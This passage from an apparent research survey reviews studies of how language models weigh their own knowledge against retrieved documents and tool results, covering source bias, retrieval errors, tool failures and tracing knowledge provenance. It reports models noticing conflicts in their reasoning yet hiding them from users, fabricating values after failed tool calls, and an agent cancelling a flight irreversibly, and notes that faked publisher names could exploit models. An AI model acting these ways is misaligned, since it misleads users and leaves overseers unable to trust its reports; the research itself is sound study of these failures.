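Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, avoided this problem by using only exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model wrote a document supporting the most tempting wrong option. The five models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. They did so less often on FaithEval, an older set of conflicts with blatant false claims.

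Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document contradicted the model's memory. The psychology documents misled the models most often and also drew the fewest warnings, so users can't assume an answer is reliable because it comes without a warning. Models that pointed out a conflict usually kept their own answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes still adopted the false one. Gemini and the two open-weight models also noted some conflicts in their reasoning but left them out of the explanation shown to the user.

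None of these tests covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which may behave differently.

### Whether the publisher's name matters

Retrieved passages usually come with a source, and a reader would give more weight to some sources than others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models do the same. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. If naming a government agency above one table and a newspaper above the other raises the probability of the first table's answer from 50% to 65%, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

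The models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 points, although the second copy added no new evidence. The shift was similar, at 34 points, when two different users each had a copy, but only 6 points when both users were named above a single copy. The models were evidently responding more to the repeated text than to the number of users it was attributed to. This is a practical weakness because websites often copy each other and a search can easily return the same claim several times.

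Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped only partly. Schuster and colleagues had more success training Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by almost 80%.

Source names seem to matter more in a model's context than in its training data, where Slocum and colleagues found almost no effect. But their training documents all supported the same claim, so the study didn't test conflicts between sources.

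Real publishers' names influence models too. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose one of three articles about the same news event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and repeated this for 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably changed which ones the models picked, and most of the larger models favoured articles labelled as left-leaning or centrist. Instructing the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. The experiment tested which article a model selects, not which facts it repeats, but an assistant that selects the news also determines which facts reach the user.

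Neither study shows that these preferences lead models to more accurate information. Schuster and colleagues invented the facts in their experiment, so neither table was true. Khan and colleagues compared the preferences with sources' credentials rather than their accuracy, with mixed results. The models consistently favoured journals whose papers attract more citations, and they picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% for computer vision. But they treated follower counts inconsistently, and their response to a source's age depended on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date.

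A publisher's name is also easy to fake, and the models do not check that a passage came from the publisher named above it. Someone could therefore exploit the models' preference for trustworthy publishers by putting such a publisher's name on their own text.

### Three ways retrieval can fail

Even when every page is accurate, a system can fetch an irrelevant passage or one on the right subject that lacks the answer. The model can also misread or ignore a good passage.

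Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) have the best recent figures on how often each occurs, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For two weeks in February 2026, they turned each day's BBC News stories in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in all. Six chatbots answered the questions using their own web search, so the results also reflect how well each one searches. Overall, the chatbots got 88.1% right. Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

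| Cause | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search found nothing adequate | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Search found a related source with different details | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or memory | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Model misread the correct source | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Other, such as badly formatted answers | 17.0% | 2.0% |

Search caused more than 70% of the errors, while misreading or ignoring good evidence caused about 12%. In one case, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English pages that gave 10–12% and based their answers on those. Accuracy was 79% on Hindi questions, compared with 89–91% for the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

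The answer key came from the BBC articles, so an answer based on another source could count as wrong without being false. The causes assigned to errors are also approximate, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The multiple-choice format made the task easier. In a one-day comparison, accuracy was about 16 points lower without answer options.

A chatbot is sometimes right to override the evidence it retrieves. Overriding evidence caused 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, against 6–10% for the other chatbots, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of the questions correctly. The error count leaves out the cases where it was right to trust its own judgment over the page it had found.

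A question that contains a false detail can be more damaging than any of these failures. Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in some of the English questions, for instance by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones. Spotting the false detail didn't guarantee a right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted it 78% of the time but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, whereas Grok 4 spotted it 59% of the time and answered 70% correctly.

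The BBC figures don't separate useless search results from relevant pages that lack the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied relevant but incomplete passages. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is wrong, so they can judge a passage without knowing the right answer. Many passages in standard tests are insufficient by this definition. In Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, 55% of the questions came with insufficient context.

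To see how models respond, people labelled the passages for 115 difficult questions, of which 55% had sufficient context.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

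The models gave a wrong answer 3–14% of the time when the passage was adequate and 15–40% of the time when it was inadequate, so they were usually more likely to answer wrongly from an incomplete passage than to misread an adequate one. The test was small and the models are two years old, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

Retrieved passages can also make models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Much of that drop is desirable, because the passages often supplied the answer. The drop is a problem when a passage seems relevant but lacks the answer, and the model answers anyway.

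Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers. On the larger question sets, models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, partly from memory and partly because an incomplete passage can supply a missing step. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict errors from whether the context was sufficient and how confident the model was in its answer. Withholding the answers with the highest predicted risk raised accuracy on the rest by up to 10 points compared with using confidence alone, although on some question sets adding information about whether the context was sufficient made no difference.

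## Tool results that are wrong

In basic retrieval, software chooses the passages and puts them in the prompt. A model that uses tools does more of the work. It writes the search query, reads the results, and can search again or check the answer another way, so it has more chances to catch an error. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how often it does. (This group, at Seoul National University, is not the one that compared fine-tuning with retrieval.)

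### Corrupted searches, summaries and calculations

The researchers gave 14 models three tools and altered the part of each tool's output that contained the answer:

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions. Another model had rewritten the search results to support a wrong answer, such as naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current one.
- **Sub-agent.** The models could ask a second AI model to summarise papers and novels. One altered summary described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
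- **Code executor.** The models solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and flipped its sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which a model's final answer repeated the false content, counting only runs in which the model received it. The override rate is the same measure, limited to questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

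| Average of 14 models | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A high adoption rate isn't necessarily a fault, because tools are meant to supply what the model lacks. The override rate is more worrying. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered search results.

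No model resisted wrong results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B abandoned under 5% of its correct answers when the code executor returned a wrong result, but 59% when web search did. The four GPT models could solve 85–94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet they adopted a false result on 49–60% of the ones they could solve.

Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions. The override rate was 33.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 34.9% for Grok 4.6, 36.5% for GPT-5.4 and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. With one run per question, these figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5 runs from 14% to 55%), so the ranking of the four models is unreliable. The results still suggest that stronger models give up a substantial share of their correct answers.

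The search test was harsh because the rewriting removed every recognised form of the right answer from the results, so a model that searched again found more pages that gave the same false answer. Believing those pages is sensible when a fact may have changed since training, but the override rate was about the same for facts that never change (54%), such as which animal orbited first, as for facts that change fast (56%).

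The code executor's fault was easier to detect. It affected every number in the output, so printing the number 1 would have exposed it. The models did catch many glaring errors. The override rate was 16% when the result had the wrong sign and 51% when the sign was right. It was also much lower for addition (13%) than for logarithms (58%), which are harder to check with a rough estimate.

On more realistic tasks, the override rate was 21% for math word problems, 47% for questions that took several searches, and 92% when a sub-agent read a long text and reported on it. The 92% figure probably overstates the problem, because the questions had four options and the model hadn't read the text, so some of its correct answers without the tool must have been guesses. When a task needed both a looked-up fact and a calculation, false results from both tools cut accuracy from over 98% to 20–26%.

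### Noticing an error without reporting it

Nearly every model ran more code when the results were false, which suggests that the models often noticed something odd. The reasoning of two Qwen models is more direct evidence. In 88–96% of the runs where they adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict, and in 64–73% it contained the correct value. (The first figure includes remarks about formatting and rounding.)

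Only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content from web search or the code executor included a warning to the user. Muse Glimmer produced two thirds of those warnings, and without that model the figure is 1.5%.

### Attempts to make models more careful

Yang and colleagues tried adding one of three instructions to the prompt. With "Compare", they told the model to weigh the tool's output against its own knowledge before answering. With "Verify", they told it to run a different kind of check if the two conflicted, and with "Disclose", to report any conflict to the user. The table shows averages for six models. "Accuracy" is the share of answers that were correct when the tool was right.

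| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Code: adoption | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

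"Verify" had the best balance, since it lowered adoption with every tool without lowering accuracy. "Compare" lowered adoption more for search and summaries, but Qwen 3 30B's accuracy with correct results fell from 91% to 72%. The model seems to have followed "Compare" partly by searching less, as it received false results on about half of the questions instead of 90%.

These gains are all small, but the experiment may underestimate how much checking helps. A second search or calculation used the same corrupted tool, so it could not confirm the correct answer. Checking would probably help more with a tool that is only sometimes wrong.

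Labels on the search results had even less effect. The models adopted the false answer 71–72% of the time whether the label named Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, though the prompt included an instruction to consider the source. They adopted it 70.3% of the time when the label was "low" reliability and 74.9% when it was "high". Source names had a clearer effect in the experiments of Schuster and colleagues, but there the model had to choose between two conflicting tables. Here every result had the same label and gave the same false answer, so the model had no better source to choose.

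Further training was no more successful. Only direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other, lowered adoption in all three models tested, by one to five points. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful tool use raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption of false results by 12 points. Each training set had only a few hundred examples, so larger ones might do better.

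After a calculation came back, a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could distinguish false results that the model went on to accept from true ones almost perfectly. This may be easier than it sounds, because the false results included wrong signs and errors of up to a hundredfold. The researchers then pushed the activity in the direction associated with false results. A gentle push lowered Qwen's adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on corrupted problems from 23% to 29%. A strong push cut its accuracy with a working tool from 100% to 10%.

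### When either source can be wrong

A model that ignored its tools would resist every false result, so a model also needs to accept correct ones. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in *MemToC*. They had each model give its best guess on 542 factual questions without a tool, then showed it a tool result they knew to be right or wrong. For example, one model correctly answered from memory that Harry Morgan played Colonel Potter in *M\*A\*S\*H*. After the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model gave that name instead.

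The table shows four small instruction-tuned models and a larger one. The last column covers cases where the tool reported that its service was unavailable.

| Model | Only memory right: gave the right answer | Only tool right: gave the right answer | Both wrong: repeated the tool | Tool error: declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 73.9% |
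| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 96% | 85% | 44% |

The small models nearly always gave the tool's answer instead of their own. They kept a correct answer less often than any model in ClashEval did when a retrieved passage contradicted it. The larger Llama was slightly better at keeping its correct answers but worse at declining when the tool was broken. It is also newer and ran in a compressed form, so size may not explain the difference.

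Two annotators read 120 responses that the four small models and an untuned version of Llama gave to false tool results. None of the responses mentioned that the tool result conflicted with what the model had learned. This is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

The ranking of the small models is unreliable because it changes with the wording of the instructions. Varlamov and colleagues used three wordings, and the share of correct answers that a model kept varied by 7 to 15 points depending on the wording. Qwen kept the most correct answers of the small models with one wording and the fewest with another. The low overall share is a more dependable result than the differences between models.

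In some models, the correct answer was still available when the model gave the wrong one. The researchers ranked possible words by how strongly the model's internal activity pointed to them just before it answered. Llama's own answer typically ranked first, even when Llama went on to repeat the tool's. Gemma's own answer ranked second, and the researchers found no trace of Qwen's with this method. Llama, at least, seems to fail at choosing between the two answers rather than at remembering its own.

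### How accurate a tool has to be

These rates make it possible to estimate when a tool is worth having. Let k be the chance that the model's memory is right and t the chance that the tool is right, and suppose the two are independent. If the model always answers correctly when both are right, and behaves otherwise like Llama 3.1 8B in the table, its accuracy is

kt + 0.171k(1 − t) + 0.931(1 − k)t

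The first term covers questions where both sources are right, the second those where only memory is right, and the third those where only the tool is right. Without the tool the accuracy would be k, so the tool helps when

t > 0.829k / (0.931 − 0.102k)

| Memory is right (k) | The tool helps if it is right more than |
|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 28% of the time |
| 50% | 47% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 90% | 89% |

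A model that simply copied its tool would benefit only if the tool were more accurate than its own memory. Llama occasionally rejects the tool's result, but this lowers the accuracy the tool needs by only one to three points. If Llama's memory is right 90% of the time and the tool 80% of the time, using the tool lowers Llama's accuracy from 90% to about 83%. A model that always recognised which source was right would reach 98% with the same tool.

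The calculation holds the two rates fixed, although they could change with the model and the questions. Llama's memory was right on only about 30% of these questions. A model whose memory was right on 90% might be more confident in its answers and keep them more often when the tool disagrees. The assumption that memory and tool are right independently of each other matters much less. If they tend to be right on the same questions, and the share where both are right is ten percentage points higher as a result, accuracy falls by only about one point.

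The formula also helps judge attempts to improve the models. Varlamov and colleagues fine-tuned each small model on examples in which the tool was right half the time. After supervised fine-tuning, Mistral kept 53.4% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong, up from 10.9%, but it used a correct tool only 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%. Gemma improved on both measures, keeping 26.9% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong and using a correct tool 91.8% of the time.

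| Estimated accuracy if memory is right 30% of the time | Tool right 30% of the time | Tool right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 29% | 82% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 32% | 65% |
| Gemma, original | 29% | 82% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 34% | 86% |

After training, Mistral gains three points with a poor tool but loses 17 with a good one, so it resists false results much more mostly because it rejects tool results more in general. These estimates are rough because the figures before and after training come from slightly different sets of questions. DPO had smaller effects but worked on the same two models, Llama and Gemma.

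Prompting involved a similar trade-off. Telling Llama to trust its own knowledge when confident made it keep 32 points more of its correct answers, but also use a correct tool 9 points less often and decline 54 points less often after a tool error. When training or prompting made a model more resistant to false results, the model usually also declined less often.

### Whether the channel itself matters

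Models could be accepting false tool results simply because they believe whatever plausible text they read. If the tool call itself adds authority, the same text should be less persuasive when it arrives another way. Yang and colleagues tested six models by presenting the same kinds of false content as a tool result, as information from the user, or as a document in the prompt.

| Override rate | Tool result | From the user | Document |
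|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 66.7% | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Code output | 39.4% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Search results and summaries were no more persuasive when they came through a tool call, and search results were more persuasive as a document. For calculations the difference was very large, but the versions differed in more than the channel. In the tool version, the instructions told the model to use the executor, and the model had written the code itself. In the other two versions, it had no tool and was given a number, so it was natural to work out the answer. The gap may reflect whether the model did the calculation at all, rather than how much it trusted the result.

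Varlamov and colleagues found the opposite for documents. They compared a tool result with the tool's description, the same result without it, and the same value in a snippet from a document search. When both the model's memory and the outside value were wrong, Qwen repeated the outside value 35 points less often from the snippet than from the tool, and Llama 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear difference. Llama also used correct values 12 points less often from the snippet, so it relied on snippets less in general and was not better at telling wrong values from correct ones.

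The two studies probably disagree because their documents were different. In Yang's study, the model read five search results with titles and text that supported the false answer. In MemToC, the "snippet" was the tool's output, little more than a name or date in a line of code, which looks normal coming from a tool but odd as an extract from a document.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) shows how much such details matter. Its three small studies used one model, Claude Opus 5, and an artificial task. The user asked which colour code belonged to an item with a meaningless name, and Claude could give one of three codes or abstain. The correct code appeared nowhere, so Claude could not know that the code it read was false.

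In the first two studies, the user told Claude to retrieve a particular record. A tool result with that record came next, followed by a statement from Claude's side of the conversation. Either the tool result or the statement, but not both, included a code for the item. In the third study, the user announced two records, told Claude to inspect both, and supplied them together in the final message, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text.

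| Study | False code adopted from the tool result | False code adopted from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 of 24 | 0 of 22 (earlier statement) |
| Second | 7 of 24 | 0 of 24 (earlier statement) |
| Third | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 (announced record) |

The first two studies seem to show that tool results carry special authority, but in the third that advantage is gone. The difference is in what the tool result contradicted. In the first two studies, the tool result was a record the user had asked for, and it contradicted an earlier remark with no stated basis. In the third, the other text was also a record, with the same fields, and the user had asked Claude to read it. Claude evidently followed whichever text the task presented as a proper source, even if it didn't come from a tool call.

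Bronder doesn't show that channels are equal, either. In the third study, Claude adopted every false code from ordinary text, so it could not have adopted them more often from a tool result. The tool's success rate also halved between the first two studies, four days apart, which shows how unstable results from such small samples are.

None of the three groups changed only the channel, and doing so may be impossible, since a tool call always comes with a request, a format and a place in the conversation. Even a sentence unrelated to trust can have an effect. When Varlamov and colleagues deleted a note saying that the tool could not be called again, Llama used correct results 9 points less often. To learn how a model will treat a tool's errors, a developer therefore has to test the model with that tool and its real instructions, not with the same errors pasted into a prompt.

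### When a tool returns nothing usable

A tool can also fail without giving a false answer, for instance by timing out or returning an empty field. The model should then report that it doesn't have the information. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They used made-up company data, such as a bank account balance, so the model could not answer from memory. It had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value.

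When given a typical instruction to base its answer on the tool's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash misled the user in 14.1% of 688 cases. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed. All but one of the misleading responses presented a value that the tool's output did not support. The other was a refusal that gave an invented reason.

| What the tool returned | Misleading responses |
|---|---|
| A placeholder marked as redacted | 45.3% |
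| A garbled value | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An explicit error or timeout | 0.0% |

In all but the last row, the tool returned a success status. The model honestly reported failures that the tool flagged, but often did not when it had to infer them. The most misleading results had something where the answer should be.

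Some of these responses passed on the unusable content instead of inventing a value, for example by giving an account balance as "#Zx!!". That would fool few people, but Sethi and colleagues also counted it as fabrication. They don't report how many responses were of this kind, so the rate of convincing false values could be well below 14%.

Misleading responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when the researchers told the model to begin with a status line marking retrieval as a success or failure, and to count empty, redacted and garbled values as failures. Telling it to verify the result, without naming an alternative to answering, only reduced them to 6.5%. The model seems to have needed an approved way not to answer. None of the nine agent frameworks that the researchers examined included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

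Every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always reported failure would have scored perfectly. Before relying on the status line, a developer would need to check that it doesn't also make the model reject good results.

Explicit errors are not always safe in other models. In the MemToC experiments, Qwen declined to answer 89% of the time when the tool returned a service-unavailable error, but only 43% of the time after a timeout or a permission error. Declining isn't always the best response, though, because the model may be able to answer from memory. On questions that Llama could answer from memory, it gave the right answer 35% of the time after a permission error and 9% after a service-unavailable error. On questions where its memory was wrong, it declined 54% of the time after a permission error and 90% after a service-unavailable error.

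Mistakes matter more when a model can act as well as answer. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a tool failure or conflicting evidence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs, averaged over eight kinds of reason to stop. Some models recognised the problem too late. In one kind of failure, the model cancelled a user's flight before discovering that there was no suitable replacement. It told the user honestly that the rebooking had failed, but the original reservation was gone.

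### A model's own note returning as a lookup

Errors in tool results can also begin with the model. Bronder describes an agent that reads a half-finished conversation and concludes that a customer is on the enterprise plan. The agent saves this to its memory store without anyone checking it. Four days later, the agent looks the customer up in a new session. The store returns the note as a tool result, with a record number and a timestamp, and it now looks like an established fact.

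Bronder did not test this example. His records were invented, and no session saved a note for another to find. But the risk follows from how such systems work. It is a problem for anyone who judges a fact by how the model acquired it, because the note reached the new session through a tool call but is no more reliable than the guess it came from.

The danger is that a returned note looks like independent confirmation. Suppose two independent sources are each right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no question. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

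0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

If one source is only a saved copy of the other, they always agree, so their agreement leaves the chance at 70%. When a model reaches a conclusion again and finds its own earlier note of it, the note adds no evidence, but both the model and the user may express more confidence.

The little evidence available on marking such notes as unchecked isn't encouraging. In the first study, one version of the record was labeled as having "unchecked" support and included a warning that retrieving it did not verify it. Claude adopted the false code from this version in 15 of 24 cases, compared with 14 of 24 from the plain record. When the record was correct, Claude gave the right code in 3 of 12 cases with the marked version, compared with 11 of 12 with the plain one. The marked version differed in several other ways, so the label may not have caused these results.

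Giving Claude a second tool that could look up the true code worked far better. In a separate run, Claude used this tool in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 false codes. The conditions were ideal, because checking had no downside, the tool was always right, and the prompt included a suggestion to use it. In the customer example, the equivalent would be looking up the plan in the billing system instead of rereading the note.

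## Tracing how a model came by a fact, and what auditors can do with it

In Bronder's customer example, the agent looked up a note that had begun as its own guess, which made the guess seem established. The way a model acquired a fact is useful as evidence only if someone can trace it correctly. Researchers have looked for signs of it in the model's internal activity, its training data and its answers about where the fact came from.

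### Signs inside the model

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's internal activity shows if an answer comes from memory or from the prompt. They first recorded how four small open models completed sentences such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of". Then they put a false statement in front, such as that Presley is a citizen of Japan. If the model answered "Japan", they labelled the answer as coming from the prompt, and if it repeated its original answer, as coming from memory. They discarded all other answers. They then trained a probe on the model's activity for some types of fact and tested it on the others.

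The best probe was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the first word of the prompt, before the false part appeared, the probes did no better than chance, so they weren't just recognising the subject. But in every example, the passage openly conflicted with the model's memory. When the two agree, the answer doesn't show which one the model used, so this method can't train or test a probe on such cases.

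A probe can also pick up activity that accompanies a choice without causing it. To test for causation, *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) changed the activity directly. The paper measured the average difference between a model's activity after a helpful document and after an irrelevant one, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered. For example, when a document said France's capital was Tokyo and the model was told to use the document, the change could make it answer "Paris" again. Pushing away from the document in this way worked for 71% of answers in OLMo 3 7B and 51% in Qwen 3 8B, and pushing towards it worked for 85% and 73% respectively. Random changes of the same size switched at most 4% of answers in all but one condition, where they switched 24%. So this part of the activity helps determine which source a model uses, at least with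 one-sentence documents about familiar facts.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, asked whether a model's activity also shows when in training it learned about something. They gave 16,000 famous people made-up names, split them into six groups, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another. A probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not seen.

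The probe seems to respond to how recently and how much the model trained on a person. When the researchers repeated one group at the end, it moved to the "most recent" position, and tripling a group's training moved it further in the same direction. Thirty more passes over all the groups mixed together cut the probe's accuracy to about 63%. The remaining signal is odd, since nothing in the mixed data distinguished the groups, and the researchers could not explain it by the model's confidence or the strength of its activity.

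The probe is less useful to an auditor than the 90% figure suggests, because it detects when a person appeared in training rather than when a particular fact did. In another test, every person appeared in both halves of training but with different questions, and the probes could tell which half had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time. Mixed training removed even this limited ability. An edited baking temperature probably resembles this harder case, since it is one new fact about a familiar subject.

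When recent facts are rare, most of a probe's flags can be wrong. If one fact in a hundred is recent, a probe that is right 90% of the time about both recent and old facts will correctly flag 90 recent facts in 10,000 and wrongly flag 990 old ones, so only one flag in twelve is right. An auditor also needs facts of known origin to train the probe. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), which sets out the task of telling edited facts from pretrained ones, notes that it is unrealistic to assume a known set of edited facts.

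### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

An auditor with access to a model's training data can search it. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training text for the open OLMo models. Its index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

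If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, exact matching can show a user which pages contain those words, and the user can judge whether to trust those pages. Liu and colleagues warn that the pages did not necessarily cause the answer. Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code leaves only short matches that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Rewording a fact could make its source hard to find in the same way.

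Influence methods look for the text that affected the model, whatever its wording. They estimate how the model's answer to a question q would change if a training passage z had been left out. The usual score is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the change in the weights that the passage pushes for, ∇L(q) is the same for the answer, and H corrects for the curvature of the loss. A high score means that training on the passage also makes the answer more probable.

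In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary text search. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and traced about 5,400 facts. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose.

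| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words, favouring rare ones) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (matches meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages influenced the model more. Many of them only made the correct answer easier to guess. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. It may have helped the model link the name to Ethiopia and so to Addis Ababa, the correct answer. An auditor who finds only such passages for an answer has some reason to suspect a lucky guess.

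The extra training step shows which passages would still change the finished model, not necessarily which ones taught it the fact. A model may have learned a common fact so early and so well that the passages stating it no longer have much effect. Retraining without those passages is a more direct test, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran on small models in *Under the Influence*. They removed the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern, checked that the retrained model had not learned it, and tested whether influence methods identified the removed sentences. On average the methods picked relevant text, but it did not always contain the fact or pattern itself.

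Repetition makes tracing harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented functions that each always return the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per function, an influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per function, it found fewer than 10%. Varied repetition also makes a fact easy to recall, so the facts a model knows best may be the hardest to trace.

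Yu and colleagues found a partial remedy. Standard methods use the ordinary training loss, whose gradient for a token with probability p is

∇L = (1 − p) · ∇L′

where L′ = −log(p / (1 − p)). Once the model has learned the telling word in a document, p is close to 1 and the word's contribution almost vanishes. Using L′ restores it. They also scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens, which stops the rest of the text from drowning them out. In the hardest version of the function test, the two changes together raised one simple method from 1% of the right documents to 100%. Either change alone brought it to about a third.

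Word matching did well throughout these tests because each function had a unique name. *DATE-LM* (2025) used a factual test that depends less on shared words, and influence methods did better than text search on it. An auditor probably needs both influence methods and text search.

Both kinds need the training data, which most commercial developers keep private. Influence methods also need a lot of storage. TrackStar's index for 365 million passages takes up 87 terabytes. An outsider who already has a suspect document can try a narrower test by checking how much fine-tuning raised the document's probability. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) improves on such tests by about four points, using a model fine-tuned on 10,000 documents for ten passes. A positive result would show that the model was trained on the document, but not that it learned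 a given fact from it.

### Asking the model

Asking the model where its answer came from would be much easier. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,708 questions that came with a user's tentative suggestion. The model had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four reruns.

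The first two columns of figures below show how often models named the suggestion. The last two are calculated from them, assuming that suggestions influence one answer in ten.

| Model | Named it when influential | Named it when not influential | Chance of influence if named | Chance of influence if not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 21% | 6% |
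| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 32% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 36% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 8B, after special training | 68% | 10% | 43% | 4% |

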